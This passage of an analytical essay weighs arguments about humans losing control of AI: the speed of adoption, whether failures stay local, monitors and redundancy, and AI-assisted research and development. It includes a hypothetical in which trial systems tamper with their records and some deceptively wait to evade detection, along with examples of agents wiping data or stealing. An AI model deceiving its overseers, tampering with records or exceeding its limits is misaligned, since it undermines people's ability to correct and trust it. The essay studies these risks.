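Grace also argues that small differences in values may be harmless, since people's values differ too. Some researchers worry that leaving one thing out of an AI's values, such as boredom, would ruin the result. She compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but an image generator that has learned from many examples rarely does.

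Learning from examples is a good answer to the worry that people will forget to write something down. It is weaker when the examples fit two different goals, as they did for the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. A trading program's mistake may also be harder to notice than a missing nose on a face, because it can stay hidden until the market changes.

Grace rewrites the usual argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from society's, seek power and can do far more than any one person, yet most people don't expect them to wipe out humanity, so anyone making the argument about AI has to explain what makes AI different. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, explains the difference by saying that companies run by AI would no longer need human workers. Both accounts therefore depend on how much work AI can take over.

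Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her points about goals mostly weaken the claim that an AI would try to seize power. They matter less for pricing software, which can harm buyers while doing what its owner wants.

### Does anyone have to react in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or customers choose a less safe system that has no reviewer. But they list many other kinds of control, including audits, monitoring, actions that people can undo, systems that stop safely when they malfunction, and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. In nuclear power stations, automated tools handle processes too fast for people, and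 people control the plant as a whole.

Trading provides evidence both for and against the premise that automated systems can act too fast for people to intervene. An automatic pause helped end the 2010 flash crash. Knight Capital's staff couldn't react in time, but largely because of how the firm had set up its systems. The premise is more likely to hold in war, where neither side can make the other's weapons pause.

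### Would failures stay local?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *An Outside View of AI Control* (Overcoming Bias, 2017) that without an intelligence explosion, most failures of control would stay local. If an AI gives bad dating advice, its customers go on bad dates, and if it runs a company badly, the investors lose money. The people who chose the system suffer most, so they have good reason to improve it.

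Hanson expects most AI to do narrow tasks, where the main dangers are bad work and hostile takeovers. AI that pursues the wrong goal very effectively would be a problem mainly in broad tasks, such as investment, management, law and government. Even there, he expects the harm to be mostly waste, as it is in large organisations today.

Hanson's argument fits Knight, which suffered most of the damage from its own mistake. It fits the German petrol stations badly, because their owners profited at drivers' expense. It also fits Minab badly, because the children there had no say in what happened. Hanson makes an exception for war, and he concedes that "local" effects grow as more of the world works together. He also thought that AI able to do nearly all jobs was probably centuries away. That now looks far too slow, but his point about who gets hurt doesn't depend on the date.

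Narayanan and Kapoor describe a failure that would not stay local, in which one company's AI agent controls almost every consumer device and wipes data on a huge scale. The company would eventually suffer in the market, but too late to help its users. Knowing how many people rely on a system, as well as how capable it is, therefore helps in judging whether its failures will spread.

### Can people learn from mistakes and change course?

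A system usually has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, its makers will shut it down and redesign it, and it will never get a more important job.

Tests can miss problems, though. One of their own examples is a program from Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Researchers found the fault only after hospitals had started using the program.

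Correcting the problems developers detect could make hidden ones more common. Suppose 95 of 100 trial systems tamper with their records whenever they can, while the other five wait because they have longer-term aims. If developers catch and reject the 95, they will keep only the five that wait. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, though this helps only if developers can understand what they find.

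Even if correction fails for years, the loss of control might be reversible. A supermarket chain can keep a few buyers who place real orders every week, which costs money but means they could train others if the chain had to stop using its software. Governments could require something similar for essential services, and Jedlička may be right that people would demand it as the damage grew. If they succeeded, only the claim that the loss is permanent would be wrong, because the years of harm would still have happened.

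### Multiplying the premises

An argument that needs several premises is less likely to be right than any one of them. If five independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

At 50% each, it is about 3%. These numbers and the ones below are illustrations, not estimates.

The premises about AI are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will be too weak to regulate AI. If they are too weak, each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise is still 50% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30%, compared with about 3% if the premises were independent.

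Dependence between premises can also make it less likely that all of them are true. Failures that spread might frighten governments into working together, which would make the premise that governments fail to cooperate less likely. The flash crash had a small effect of this kind, because regulators responded with new rules.

As Sotala argued, there may also be more than one route to the same result. Two independent routes with a 33% chance each give a 55% chance that at least one leads there. If each route has five premises at 80% but they share three of them, the chance is

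0.8³ × (1 − 0.36²) ≈ 45%,

where 0.36 is the chance that at least one of a route's two remaining premises is false.

Splitting an argument's premises can make it look weaker without any change in the facts. Five independent premises at 80% each give a total of 33%, but if one of them, "people can't check or step in in time", is split into two independent premises at 80% each, the total falls to 26%. The optimistic view can also need several things to be true. If trading, pricing, targeting, diplomacy and government each have an independent 80% chance of avoiding a lasting loss of control, the chance that all five avoid it is also 33%.

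### Could people with AI tools keep up with AI agents?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 against comparing AI with humans working alone. They instead compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI. They accept that AI will beat people at many technical jobs, but doubt that the all-AI company would have a decisive advantage.

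Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how far ahead a system has to plan. They count designing software or a bridge as short-term work, because somebody can judge the result on its own merits. A strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until people have tried it. They think the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much with such strategies. The best weather models are much better than simple ones for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for longer forecasts.

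Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to have the highest scores.

Long-term plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than 1% of attempts will get through 500 steps. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back ten years to try another plan.

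Critics replied that money and technology accumulate, unlike weather. A company that can't predict the next decade can still save, buy computers and wait for an opportunity. Competing firms might also adopt an AI with long-term aims even if it gave them only a small advantage. The Swedish data show who gets promoted, but they are weak evidence about what a far more capable mind could do in the job. Short-term training might also produce long-term aims by accident, as in the example of the five systems that waited.

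Since 2022, AI has become much better at long tasks. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, and Claude Opus 4.6 can handle software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Clark's *Import AI 453* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild complex programs on their own. These results weaken the claim that AI will be useful mainly for short tasks, but they don't refute the claim about strategy, because a rebuilt program can be checked against the original.

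Grace argues that most human power comes from knowledge and cooperation that society has built up. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. An AI slightly smarter than any human therefore wouldn't automatically be more powerful than humanity. Its power would also depend on whether people let it own property, hold jobs or make decisions. This makes a sudden takeover seem less likely, but competition already gives people reasons to hand more decisions to AI.

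If Barak and Edelman are right, it would be harder for an AI to take over, but people could still lose control of narrow systems. Barak and Edelman count systems that trade shares as short-term AI, and choosing a target or setting tomorrow's petrol price is also a short-term task.

### Will slow adoption give people time?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that new AI methods take decades to change the world, because someone has to turn a method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until their owners rearranged them around production lines.

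"AI as Normal Technology" found that AI, like earlier technologies, is being adopted slowly. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime, most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement would follow these patterns.

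Some agents, including Muse, have spread faster since then. But Muse's most common use was shopping, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about decisions with serious consequences. Their prediction is harder to defend for organisations that already run on software. A trading firm, for example, can raise a program's spending limit in minutes without rebuilding its offices.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) grants that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It disputes the essay's predictions that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal to loss of control, because people who can be talked out of resisting are less likely to correct a mistake.

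Narayanan and Kapoor think serious dangers remain even with slow adoption. They worry about rising inequality, concentrated power and weaker democracy, but consider these unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether people could recover from such harms.

Kapoor also wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with people who expect much faster progress. The paper supports outside audits and opposes letting AI control critical systems autonomously. People can oppose such control without agreeing on how quickly AI will improve.

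### Does using AI for defence help?

AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company can use AI to search its own software for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds them. Barak writes in *State of AI safety* (2026) that models can now monitor other models. He also says that models remain vulnerable to deliberate attempts to trick them, and that society isn't ready for AI.

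A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses ten faults in every 100. About one fault gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but all ten do if the monitors are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, so the second monitor adds no protection.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code, much of which Claude also wrote. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past incidents on its website. But Claude had also come to produce more code than people could review, so the company now depends on the reviewer, and switching it off could mean either checking much less code or writing much less of it.

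Using different systems reduces shared mistakes, but it doesn't stop them from reacting badly to one another. The two programs that drove up the price of the book about flies, for example, followed different rules. A simple price cap would have stopped both without another AI having to understand what they were doing.

### What if AI is already improving itself?

The arguments in this debate leave out recursive self-improvement, but AI already does some of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure had been below 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,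 the company said it planned to let outside evaluators check such figures.

In an October assessment, the research organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

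Automating part of the research doesn't necessarily cause an explosion. If 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, but the remaining 10% would take up all the time.

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models improved on the choice only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions. In a separate experiment on supervising AI, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized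 models.

AI contributes to its own improvement, but people still direct it. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argues that developers must not let such self-improvement happen without human oversight. He was responding to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough.

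"Without recursive self-improvement" may therefore be a poor description of the future. The assumption is still useful for finding causes, just as a drug trial might keep patients' diets the same even though diets change in real life. Knight lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes, and the software didn't improve during that time. If people can lose control of AI while its abilities stay fixed, then self-improvement isn't the only cause, and preventing it won't be enough.

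Newer models could cause trouble even if progress stopped today. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software. Defenders couldn't quickly fix them all, so finding weaknesses was no longer what held them back.

Self-improvement would probably make several of the premises more likely. Tests would go out of date sooner, regulators would have less time to act, and companies would have more reason to race. Self-improvement would also bring back the danger in Mennen's first ordering, where AI becomes good enough at research before it can take over. But a developer that keeps people in charge of all its research could still sell a bank an agent with no spending limit.
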